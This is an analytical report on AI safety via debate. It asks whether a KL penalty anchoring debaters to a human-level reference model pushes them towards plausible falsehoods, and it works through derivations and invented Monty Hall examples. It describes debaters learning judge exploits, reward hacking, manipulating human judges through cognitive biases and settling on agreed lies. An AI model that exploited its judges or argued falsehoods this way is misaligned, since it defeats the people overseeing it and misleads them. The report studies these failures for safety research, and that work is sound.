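# Whether anchoring AI debaters to a human-level model favours plausible falsehoods

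## What does it mean to anchor an AI debater to a human-level model?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines each debater's training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could never find the answer alone could still tell which of two strong opponents had the better case.

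AI debaters trained to win arguments may pick up strange or manipulative habits. Anchoring is meant to limit this. A developer takes a second, fixed model that argues roughly as people do, and lowers the debater's reward in proportion to how far its arguments drift from what the fixed model would produce. This may also discourage true arguments that people rarely make.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from going easy on the other. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service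 takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point still in dispute, rather than every fact about the two destinations.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who lies faces a similarly skilled opponent who is rewarded for exposing the lie. If refuting a lie is easier than lying, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

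The theoretical argument for debate replaces the human judge with a simple program that can run only fairly short computations. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length and almost certainly extends far beyond what the judge could solve alone. A debater that is penalised for departing from a human-level model may not meet the condition of perfect play, because it no longer aims only at winning.

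They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge saw six pixels of an image, and two debaters, one honest and one assigned to lie, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. The debaters chose pixels using a search that initially gave every candidate the same weight, so the best moves for the honest debater and the liar started out equally likely. A language model, by contrast, starts out favouring some outputs over others. Results with language have also been more mixed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters hold information the judge lacks, but has not so far shown the same benefit when they have little or no such advantage.

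### Training a language model to win

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the fragments in an argument gives the probability that the model will write that whole argument. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The model writes many arguments, each argument receives a score, which in debate is the judge's verdict, and training then makes the high-scoring arguments more likely.

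*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a current laboratory example, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One Google DeepMind model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, the critic, who reads her solution and argues against it. A weaker, frozen model votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, and both rewards update the same weights. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the team, explain in a post with the same title that actual use keeps only Alice's first answer, and the critic's role is to make the training signal accurate.

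Truth affects that reward only so far as it sways the judge, and other things sway judges too. An argument that wins through a flaw in the judge rather than on its merits is a judge exploit, and training reinforces it just as it would a good argument. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find such flaws unless something in the process prevents it, and their own critic did find some.

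Human judges have flaws of this kind as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or by changing where existing facts appeared. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The team kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the figure describes manipulation selected because it seemed likely to work, though training against a judge selects in much the same way.

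### The reference model and the penalty

The reference model is the fixed model from which the developer measures the debater's departures. Often it is the model from before reinforcement learning began. Here it is a model that argues at about human level, such as one trained only to imitate human writers.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the debater gives to an argument y, and ρ(y) for the probability that the reference gives to it. Then

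KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sum runs over all arguments and the natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two arguments are available, and that the reference uses A nine times in ten and B once in ten. A debater that uses each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which comes to −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. Other habits give other values:

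| Debater's use of A and B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0 nats |
| Always A | 0.11 nats |
| Half and half | 0.51 nats |
| Always B | 2.30 nats |

The penalty is close to zero if the debater settles on the reference's most likely argument, but more than twenty times larger if it settles on the rare one. This difference comes from the order of the two distributions. The sum weights each term by the debater's probabilities, so the penalty is large where the debater puts a lot of probability on something to which the reference gives little, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reversing the order would instead penalise the debater for abandoning things the reference often does.

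A real argument can be worded in countless ways, each with a tiny probability under the reference model. The table uses the sum of these probabilities, which is the argument's reference probability. If a debater always makes the same argument but varies its wording as the reference model would, it is penalised only for its choice of argument.

The anchored debater trains to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π, ρ).

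The anchor is the second term. Its strength, β, is the reward a debater loses per nat of divergence from the reference. At β = 0 the anchor has no effect, and at a very large β the debater stays a copy of the reference regardless of how the judge decides. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for always arguing B and about 0.01 for always arguing A.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model on this kind of objective. The reward came from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between texts. They gave several reasons for the penalty: it keeps the outputs varied, keeps them coherent and on topic, and stops the policy (the model in training) from moving outside the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. When they let the policy move further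 from the original model, it earned higher reward but wrote less natural text. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still justifies the penalty in nearly the same way, as a guard against exploiting the reward model's errors.

Both concerns carry over to debate. A judge can only assess an argument they can follow, and people have a fair idea of how reliable human judgement is only when the arguments are human-like. An anchor penalises a debater for moving away from such arguments towards ones that merely work on the judge. Other constraints are possible. Kenton and colleagues used a word limit on the critic, though they concede that it also kept the critic from making some points with enough nuance.

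### Where the idea comes from

The formula is older than today's large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) treated a trained sequence model as a prior and optimised a new model for reward while keeping it close to the old one. This became the usual restraint for language models trained on human preferences, although Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists several 2026 agent-training recipes that have dropped it.

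Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a more general worry, that an agent which maximises any imperfect measure of success will find ways of scoring well that nobody intended. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market. Her alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a set of human demonstrations, would produce, and picks at random from the top fraction. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth can make no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the source. Its KL divergence from the source is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as that of the debater that always argues B.

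For debate, Irving and colleagues had already mentioned the option of training debaters partly on statements that people provide. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a more detailed combination of debate and imitation. It rewards debaters for winning and applies a separate imitation loss when their outputs differ from what a human with access to the model would answer. It suggests three ways to combine the two: add them with a weight, maximise winning subject to a minimum standard of imitation, or fold the imitation loss into the reward. The last is the closest to an anchor, though Hubinger's imitation target improves as the model improves, whereas a reference model stays fixed.

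A commenter on the proposal doubted that debate would keep its benefits under the mixture. The case for debate depends on the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and human habits can shift that equilibrium. The commenter gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The best adviser for that player recommends paper half the time instead of a third. Hubinger replied that he was not much worried because he mostly wanted the process to end in imitation, but a developer who wants to find the truth through the debate itself cannot give that answer.

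The word "anchor" comes from game-playing research. Programs that learn chess or Go purely by playing themselves reach superhuman strength, but they often make moves that people struggle to understand, even when they can query the program. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore tied the search for good moves to an "anchor policy" that imitates human players. In chess, a model that imitates players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of those players' moves by itself, 54.3% with search moderately tied to it, and 52.4% with search tied much more loosely. With some settings, search beat the plain imitator in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves better.

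That is encouraging for anchors, up to a point. An anchor penalises an excellent move that almost no human would play as heavily as a silly one. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so the worst effect is some loss of strength. In a debate, the judge decides who has won, and if both debaters avoid the excellent move, the judge may never learn that it existed.

### The Monty Hall problem, with and without a careful host

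In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. Over 300 games, the first pick is right in about 100, and in the other 200 the host reveals the only other goat, which leaves the car behind the remaining door. Most people first think the chance is one half because two doors remain.

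Now suppose the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. In the 100 games where the contestant's first pick was right, the host always reveals a goat. In the other 200, the host reveals the car about half the time, which leaves about 100 games with a goat. Switching wins about 100 of the 200 games in which a goat appears, so the chance is one half and "switch, it doubles your chances" is now wrong.

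The two puzzles show that how intuitive people find an answer is different from how likely a reference model is to produce the argument for it. The standard answer is unintuitive, but explanations of it are all over the web, so a reference model trained on web text will very likely produce the right argument, and an anchor will barely penalise it. The random-host answer matches the beginner's hunch, but the sound argument for it, which counts the games in which the host reveals the car, appears in far less text. The beginner's reasoning, "two doors, so half each", gives the right number here but fails in the standard game, as a good critic would point out. The famous two-thirds argument, though wrong for the random-host game, fits its description almost word for word.

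In this report, an unintuitive truth is a sound argument for a true answer, where the argument has low reference probability, regardless of how intuitive people find it. A plausible falsehood is a persuasive argument for a false answer, where the argument has high reference probability. With a random host, the argument that counts spoiled games is an unintuitive truth, and the two-thirds argument is a plausible falsehood. If these have the reference probabilities of B and A in the table, respectively, then at β = 0.1 a debater that always counts the games must win about 22 percentage points more often than one that always gives the famous answer to score equally on the training objective.

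Irving and colleagues worried about a related problem, a judge who already believes the false answer and will not be persuaded otherwise. The anchor has a separate, earlier effect, because it changes which arguments the debaters present to the judge.

Training penalises an anchored debater more for an argument the reference model is less likely to produce, whether or not the argument is true. If the reference model rarely produces the truth and often produces a persuasive falsehood, arguing for the truth carries a larger penalty for the same chance of winning. Unless the judge favours the truth by enough to offset the difference, training will make the debater argue for the falsehood more often than the truth.

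## How does the anchor weigh an argument's familiarity against its chance of winning?

The 22-point handicap in the random-host puzzle came from comparing two debaters that each use only one argument. A trained debater can mix its arguments, and a few lines of algebra give the exact mix that is uniquely best under the training objective.

If the opponent and the judge are held fixed, each argument a has a definite win chance w(a), averaged over the opponent's replies and the judge's votes. In a real training run the opponent also learns, so the win chances shift, but the fixed case isolates the anchor's effect.

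### The best mix of arguments

With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, the debater maximises

Σ π(a) × w(a) − β × Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ).

Write g(a) for ρ(a) × exp(w(a)/β). Because w(a) equals β × ln(exp(w(a)/β)), the win chance can move inside the logarithm, which leaves

−β × Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / g(a) ).

The values g(a) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

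π*(a) = ρ(a) × exp(w(a)/β) / Z.

The objective is now β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The debater can't change the first part, and the second part is a penalty that falls to zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the single best mix.

Researchers who train language models know this result well. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves it for a player whose actions have known expected payoffs, as a debater's do against a fixed opponent. The application below to truth and falsehood in debate is a derivation, not an experimental finding.

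In the best mix, each argument's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its chance of winning, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Ten extra percentage points of win chance make an argument 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 0.1, and 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.01.

These values of β depend on the reward scale. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the rewards and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the reward for losing were −1 instead of 0, the difference in reward between winning and losing would double, and β = 0.2 would have the effect that β = 0.1 has here.

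The formula also limits how far training can raise an argument's probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that the best policy under such a penalty keeps a bounded ratio to the reference. Here win chances lie between 0 and 1, so no argument can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 0.1 that is about 22,000 times, a much looser cap than the factor of ten for a quantilizer that uses the top tenth. Even so, an argument that starts at one in a million could reach only about 2%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference gives every successful answer a probability of exactly zero, the trained policy does too. Language models rarely give any text zero probability, so very small probabilities are the more realistic worry.

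### Why all the wordings count together

The formulas use an argument's reference probability, pooled over all its wordings, because the probability of a single text would give absurd results. Suppose the reference gives each fragment of text a probability of one half. A text of 200 fragments then has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and one of 300 fragments about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. This difference of 69 nats comes entirely from length. But a longer argument also has many more possible wordings, and a debater does not have to repeat a single one.

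Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) supply the mathematics for pooling in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, a study of how models lose old skills. They prove that when outputs fall into two classes that do not overlap, the KL divergence between two models is exactly the sum of two parts. One part compares how often the models use each class, and the other compares how they distribute their outputs within each class. The same algebra works for any number of classes. With one class per argument, the within-class part is zero for a debater that words each argument as the reference would.

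If all wordings of an argument win equally often, the debater does best to keep the reference's wording. If some win more often, training also shifts the wording towards those. Suppose the truth wins 80% of the time in most wordings but 90% of the time in one wording out of a hundred. At β = 0.025, the better wording ends up with about 36% of the truth's appearances, and the debater argues for the truth about as often as if every wording won 81% of the time. Catchy phrasing helps a falsehood in the same way.

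*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) separates differences of strategy from differences of wording, and shows that the randomness of a model's word choices is a poor guide to how many strategies it uses. A debater that only rephrased one falsehood could look varied by that measure.

### Truth against falsehood

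To compare a true argument T with a false one F, divide one probability by the other. The total Z cancels, and taking logarithms gives

ln( π*(T) / π*(F) ) = ln( ρ(T) / ρ(F) ) + ( w(T) − w(F) ) / β.

The left side is the log-odds of truth against falsehood. The first term on the right measures how familiar the two arguments are, and it is negative when the truth is rarer under the reference. The last term is the win gap divided by β. If the truth is rarer but wins more often, the falsehood leads whenever

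β > win gap / ln( ρ(F) / ρ(T) ).

If the truth is rarer and wins no more often than the falsehood, the falsehood leads at every β above zero.

Rearranging the inequality shows that the truth needs a win gap of β × ln( ρ(F) / ρ(T) ). With the random-host numbers and β = 0.1, this is the 22 percentage points found earlier. Each time the truth becomes ten times rarer relative to the falsehood, the required gap grows by 2.3 × β, which is 23 percentage points at β = 0.1 and 2.3 percentage points at β = 0.01.

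These handicaps can become too large for any judge to offset. At β = 0.1, a truth 10,000 times rarer than the falsehood needs a win gap of 92 points to be chosen equally often. A truth 100,000 times rarer needs 115 points, which is impossible because the gap cannot exceed 100. Even with a flawless judge, who always sides with the truth, a debater facing the 10,000-fold difference at β = 0.1 would choose the truth only about 69% of the time. It would choose the falsehood the other 31%, despite being certain to lose, because the familiar argument incurs so little penalty.

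### An example with three arguments

The comparison changes once there is also a judge exploit. Take three arguments with invented numbers:

| Argument | Reference probability | Win chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unintuitive truth | 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 0.80 |
| Plausible falsehood | 1 in a hundred (10⁻²) | 0.50 |
| Judge exploit | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.95 |

The formula gives the following shares among the three:

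| Anchor strength β | Truth | Falsehood | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.01% | 99.99% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.001% |
| 0.025 | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | almost none | 99.97% |

About 99% of the time, the reference model produces arguments other than the three in the table. Those arguments could make up a large part of the debater's output, but they do not change the odds between any two of the three.

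At β = 0.1, a debater that always argued the truth would incur a penalty of 1.38, more than the reward of 1 for a certain win. It can still argue the truth occasionally, but if the truth has a 0.80 chance of winning, it can make up at most about 0.3% of what the debater argues, whatever other arguments are available.

At β = 0.025, the truth's handicap against the falsehood falls to 23 points, less than its 30-point advantage with the judge. The exploit is a thousand times rarer than the truth, which gives it a 17-point handicap, slightly more than its 15-point advantage with the judge, so the truth leads both. At β = 0.01, the exploit's handicap falls to 7 points, less than its 15-point advantage, and the exploit leads instead.

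The truth leads only when β is between 0.022 and 0.033. Above that range the falsehood leads, and below it the exploit does. The truth's share peaks at 71%, when β is about 0.027.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents "mode collapse", the tendency of a trained model to give only one kind of answer. This guarantee is much weaker than the phrase suggests, because it only means that every argument keeps a probability above zero. At β = 0.01, the falsehood in the example meets that condition with a probability of about three in ten trillion.

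### When no setting favours the truth

Small changes to the numbers can close the window between β = 0.022 and β = 0.033. If the truth wins 75% of the time instead of 80%, it beats the falsehood only when β is below 0.027 and beats the exploit only when β is above 0.029, so no value of β lets it beat both. At β = 0.028, the truth has 28% of the probability, behind the falsehood at 37% and the exploit at 35%.

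The general condition can be shown on a graph with each argument's win chance on the vertical axis and its reference probability on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The truth leads at some value of β only if its point lies above the straight line from the exploit to the falsehood. In the example, the line falls from 0.95 to 0.50 over seven powers of ten and is at about 0.757 at the truth's reference probability, so a win chance of 0.80 puts the truth above the line and 0.75 puts it below.

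The window of β values that favour the truth also closes if exploits are more common. With the truth's chance of winning back at 0.80, one exploit with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹ is enough to close it. Ten exploits at 10⁻⁹ each are also enough, if each wins 95% of the time and their probabilities are added together. A judge with one flaw may well have others, so the small probability of any one exploit is not very reassuring. If the judge has no flaws that a debater can use, the lower limit on β disappears and any value between zero and 0.033 favours the truth.

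A developer also normally sets β once for a whole training run, while the window differs between questions. Suppose that on a second question the truth is again 10,000 times rarer than the falsehood, but wins only 60% of the time against the falsehood's 50%. β must then be below 0.011 for the truth to become more likely than the falsehood. At that setting, the exploit has 99.9% of the probability on the first question.

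### The penalty measures only rarity

The formula has no term for whether an argument is sound. If the labels in the example were swapped, so that the argument with a reference probability of one in a billion and a 95% win chance was a brilliant proof and the one-in-a-million argument was a trick, the numbers in the tables would not change. An anchor strong enough to suppress the trick in the original example would then suppress the proof.

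*SAGE* (2026) describes this problem for models trained on questions with checkable answers. It argues that the penalty keeps training stable while "systematically neglecting rare but reward-valid trajectories", meaning unusual lines of reasoning that reach the right answer. But its plain-language summary warns that removing the anchor can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward, so *SAGE* changes what the model is anchored to.

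Debate is a harder case than tasks with checkable answers. When an answer can be checked, the reward at least separates right from wrong, so a rare argument that is rewarded probably deserves it. In a debate, exploits are rewarded too, so the reward and the anchor can both score the same argument wrongly. The anchor helps only if exploits happen to be rarer under the reference model than sound but unusual arguments, by a large enough factor to offset the exploits' higher chance of winning.

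### Arguments that win equally often

Lowering β helps the true answer only if the judge prefers it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers earn the same reward, the best policy keeps them in exactly the ratio they had under the reference, for any β above zero. The proof sets the last term of the log-odds formula to zero. The researchers also show that the same holds when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the reverse order.

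If the truth and the falsehood in the example each won 80% of the time, the debater would choose the falsehood 10,000 times as often as the truth, even if the anchor were a thousand times weaker. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this preference survives as β approaches zero. Differences in reward come to outweigh the KL term, but the KL term still decides between policies with equal rewards unless β is exactly zero.

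For two answers with unequal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the value of β at which the policy's preference switches from one to the other. This is the threshold given above in a different notation. They tested it in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs and two good regions, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. They predicted a switch at β = 0.132 from the reference probabilities, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They also point out that a weak anchor greatly amplifies reward differences. At β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

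Their test with a real language model fits the theorem less closely. They asked a model with three billion parameters for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave full reward for both. Across several values of β and several repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured before training. The theorem also predicts that the model will favour 1, but less strongly, since a policy that kept the original ratio would still have answered 2 some of the time.

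Nicolicioiu and colleagues got a result closer to the theory in their own simulation, which also had 100 possible actions. A standard reinforcement-learning method kept both rewarded regions at every β above zero. They argue that such methods tend to narrow a model's outputs because of the optimisation process, not because the best policy is itself narrow. If that is right, the formula somewhat overstates the share of rare arguments, because real training can lose an argument to which the ideal solution would give a modest share. They also prove that another training method, self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, can widen the gap between common and rare answers that are equally correct.

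GX-Chen and colleagues propose paying a bonus for good but rare answers, which requires some way of knowing which answers are good.

### Two different comparisons

Whether the anchor favours falsehoods depends on what a developer would do without it. One alternative is to train the same debaters with β set to zero, in which case an ideally trained debater would always use the argument with the highest win chance. If the exploit in the example is available, the debater uses it, and an anchor with β = 0.025 raises the truth's share from zero to 68%. If there is no exploit, the unanchored debater always argues the truth, and an anchor with β = 0.1 makes it argue the falsehood almost every time. The case against anchoring is therefore strongest when the judge has few flaws, because the anchor is then least needed.

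*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. That is compatible with the work of GX-Chen and colleagues, since the reward term causes the concentration and the reference model determines which answers start with an advantage. In a debate, the KL penalty can help or harm, depending on which argument the judge would otherwise have rewarded.

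The other alternative is to skip reinforcement learning and use the reference model itself as the debater. The anchored debater argues the truth more often than the reference does whenever the truth wins more often than the falsehood, because training shifts the log-odds of truth against falsehood by the win gap divided by β. In the example at β = 0.1, the odds improve twentyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. The anchored debater still argues the falsehood nearly all the time, but that tendency comes from the reference, and training has reduced it.

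This second comparison depends heavily on the sign of the win gap. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an identity showing that one policy scores better than another when its extra reward exceeds β times its extra divergence. The reference has no divergence from itself, so the best anchored policy must win at least as often as the reference does, but it need not be more truthful. If the judge prefers the falsehood by ten points, training at β = 0.1 makes the odds of truth 2.7 times worse than under the reference, and training at β = 0.01 makes them 22,000 times worse. In this case, a strong anchor keeps the odds of truth closer to the reference's, which may already be low.

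Both comparisons assume that training finds the best policy, which is doubtful for very rare arguments. Reinforcement learning can directly reward only what the debater writes. A debater that starts from the reference and makes 100,000 attempts at the question in the example has about a 10% chance of producing the truth at least once, and a 0.01% chance of producing the exploit. Setting β to zero does not change these initial odds, so some of the truth's disadvantage comes from the starting model and remains when that model is trained without the anchor. Practice on other questions may help, because a debater that has learned to count cases elsewhere becomes more likely to try it here.

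## What happens to the equilibrium when the opponent is anchored too?

The calculations so far assume a fixed opponent, but in training both debaters learn at once. A developer who uses one model for both sides will usually anchor both. When both are learning, each side's best mix of arguments depends on the other's mix.

Write w(a, b) for the chance that the first debater wins with argument a when the second argues b, and w(a, π₂) for the average of that chance over everything an opponent with policy π₂ might argue. The one-player formula still gives the best mix for each side:

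π₁(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp( w(a, π₂) / β )

π₂(b) ∝ ρ(b) × exp( (1 − w(π₁, b)) / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An anchored equilibrium is a pair of policies that satisfies both lines at once, so that neither penalised debater gains by changing its own policy.

### Why there is only one anchored equilibrium

The penalties seem to spoil the zero-sum structure of debate, since both debaters can lose reward together. But if they choose their arguments simultaneously, neither can affect the other's penalty, and adding that penalty to a debater's own reward changes nothing about what it should do. With this addition, the first debater maximises

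w(π₁, π₂) − β × KL(π₁, ρ) + β × KL(π₂, ρ)

and the second minimises the same quantity. The game is zero-sum again, and standard theorems guarantee that it has an equilibrium.

Suppose the game had two equilibria. In a zero-sum game, a player's policy from one equilibrium is a best reply to the opponent's policy from the other. If the first debater's policy differed between the two equilibria, it would have two best replies to the same opponent, but the one-player formula gives only one. The same argument applies to the second debater, so the two equilibria must be identical.

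*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states this result for a training method in which two policies answer the same prompt and a model of human preferences picks the better answer. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the solution in the same form as the two lines above and call it a quantal response equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players choose better moves more often than worse ones but sometimes choose badly. If all moves had equal payoffs, players in the classic version would choose each equally often, while an anchored debater would still favour the moves humans tend to make.

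Without penalties, a debate can have many equilibria. If the judge cannot tell a true answer from a false one, any mix of the two, including complete honesty, does equally well. With anchoring, the only equilibrium is the mix that has the same ratio of true to false answers as the reference model.

Training may still fail to reach the equilibrium. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an algorithm whose KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T steps, where β is the strength of the anchor. If the anchor is ten times weaker, guaranteeing the same distance takes about a hundred times as many steps. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) found that a related method can fail in matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.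 The method penalised both sudden changes of policy and straying from an even mix of moves. With the second penalty at 0.5 the policies settled, but at 0.3 they circled the solution indefinitely.

### When both debaters give the same false answer

In the format that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater states its own answer, so both may give the same one. Suppose there is one true answer and one false answer, the true one beats the false one with probability v, and debaters who agree each win half the time. If the opponent always gives the false answer, a debater wins with probability v by giving the true answer and 0.5 by giving the false one. If the opponent always gives the true answer, the debater wins with probability 0.5 by giving the true answer and 1 − v by giving the false one. The true answer's advantage is v − 0.5 in both cases, and it stays the same if the opponent mixes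 the two answers.

The gap therefore cannot exceed 50 points, however good the judge is. Take a truth that is 10,000 times rarer than the falsehood under the reference. The shares of truth at the anchored equilibrium are:

| Anchor strength β | Judge sides with truth 80% of the time | Judge always sides with truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.9% | 69% |
| 0.025 | 94% | almost 100% |

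Against a fixed opponent that the truth always beat and the falsehood never beat, the debater told the truth 69% of the time at β = 0.1. When the opponent is anchored too, the debater tells the truth only 1.5% of the time, even with an equally flawless judge. A false answer loses only if the other debater contradicts it, and in about 97% of these debates both sides give the same false answer, so the judge has nothing to decide.

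A format with a dedicated critic avoids this because it rewards the critic for attacking whatever answer it sees. But the critic still has to find the right attack, which may also be rare under the reference model.

### How many wins can an anchor cost?

Jacob and colleagues studied chess and also games in which players move simultaneously. Their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, repeatedly adjusts each player's policy towards moves that would have scored well, while pulling it towards the anchor policy. They prove two results about the average policy over a long run.

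The first limits the policy's KL divergence from the anchor policy to the range of possible rewards divided by the anchor strength β. In a debate where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the limit is 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. This is loose enough that a debater could always use an argument that the anchor policy produces once in 22,000 attempts.

The second result is about winning in a two-player zero-sum game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies, not counting any penalties. Jacob and colleagues prove that the anchored players come close to one, in the sense that neither could win more than β × ln(1/p) extra by switching, where p is the smallest probability the reference gives to any move. This limit is nearly useless for debate as it stands, because if the least likely argument has a probability of one in a billion and β = 0.1, the limit is 2.07, although nobody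 can gain more than 1.

A small change to their proof gives a more informative bound. Pick any argument a with reference probability p. A debater that always used it would win with probability w(a) and incur a penalty of β × ln(1/p). The best mix must score at least as well, so

win chance of the best mix − its own penalty ≥ w(a) − β × ln(1/p).

The penalty on the left is never negative, so dropping it leaves

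win chance of the best mix ≥ w(a) − β × ln(1/p).

An anchored debater's chance of winning is thus at most β × ln(1/p) lower than the chance it would have by making an argument with reference probability p against the same opponent. If p is one in 10,000, this limit is 92 percentage points at β = 0.1 and 9 points at β = 0.01.

In practice, the loss grows with the strength of the anchor, at least in a small game. Jacob and colleagues found that stronger anchoring made a policy easier for a well-prepared opponent to beat in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. A weak anchor may even help against opponents that play like humans. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, their program scored about 5% better with a weak anchor than with none when it faced six copies of a model that imitates people. The second theorem doesn't apply to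 Diplomacy because it covers only two-player games.

None of these bounds measures how often a debater tells the truth. In the earlier example with three arguments, the debater at β = 0.01 used the judge exploit 99.97% of the time, so it won almost as often as possible but was almost never honest. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues need separate arguments that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game and that debaters in such an equilibrium rarely make mistakes. The theorems of Jacob and colleagues help only with the first argument.

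The word "approximate" also weakens the second. If the truth wins 80% of the time and the falsehood 50%, a debater that always lies does 30 percentage points worse than the best it could do. A guarantee that allows a larger gap than that doesn't rule out constant lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds a similar fragility in its formal model of learning from debates, where a slightly unreliable verifier (the equivalent of the judge) can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

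### A rebuttal that the critic rarely makes

Because debaters take turns, a lie that the right reply would defeat may succeed if the critic seldom gives that reply. In the random-host puzzle, the first speaker can say truthfully that switching wins half the time, or falsely that it wins two times in three. Most critics answer the false claim with the beginner's "two doors, so half each", a generic reply that a judge who knows the Monty Hall problem will reject, instead of the precise rebuttal, which counts the games in which the host reveals the car.

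In an example with invented numbers, the false claim wins 90% of the time against a generic reply and 20% against the precise rebuttal. The rebuttal has a reference probability of one in 10,000 after the false claim. The true claim wins 70% of the time, whatever the critic says.

The rebuttal improves the critic's chance of winning by 70 points. By the one-player formula, its odds against a generic reply are about 0.0001 × exp(0.7/β), which gives:

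| Anchor strength β | How often the critic uses the rebuttal | How often the false claim wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 83% |
| 0.07 | 69% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 21% |

At a β of 0.1, the lie beats the truth by 13 points, but at 0.05 it trails by 49. The two claims do equally well at a β of about 0.084, where the critic uses the rebuttal in two of every seven replies. Above that value, the lie does better than the truth even if the first speaker has no anchor.

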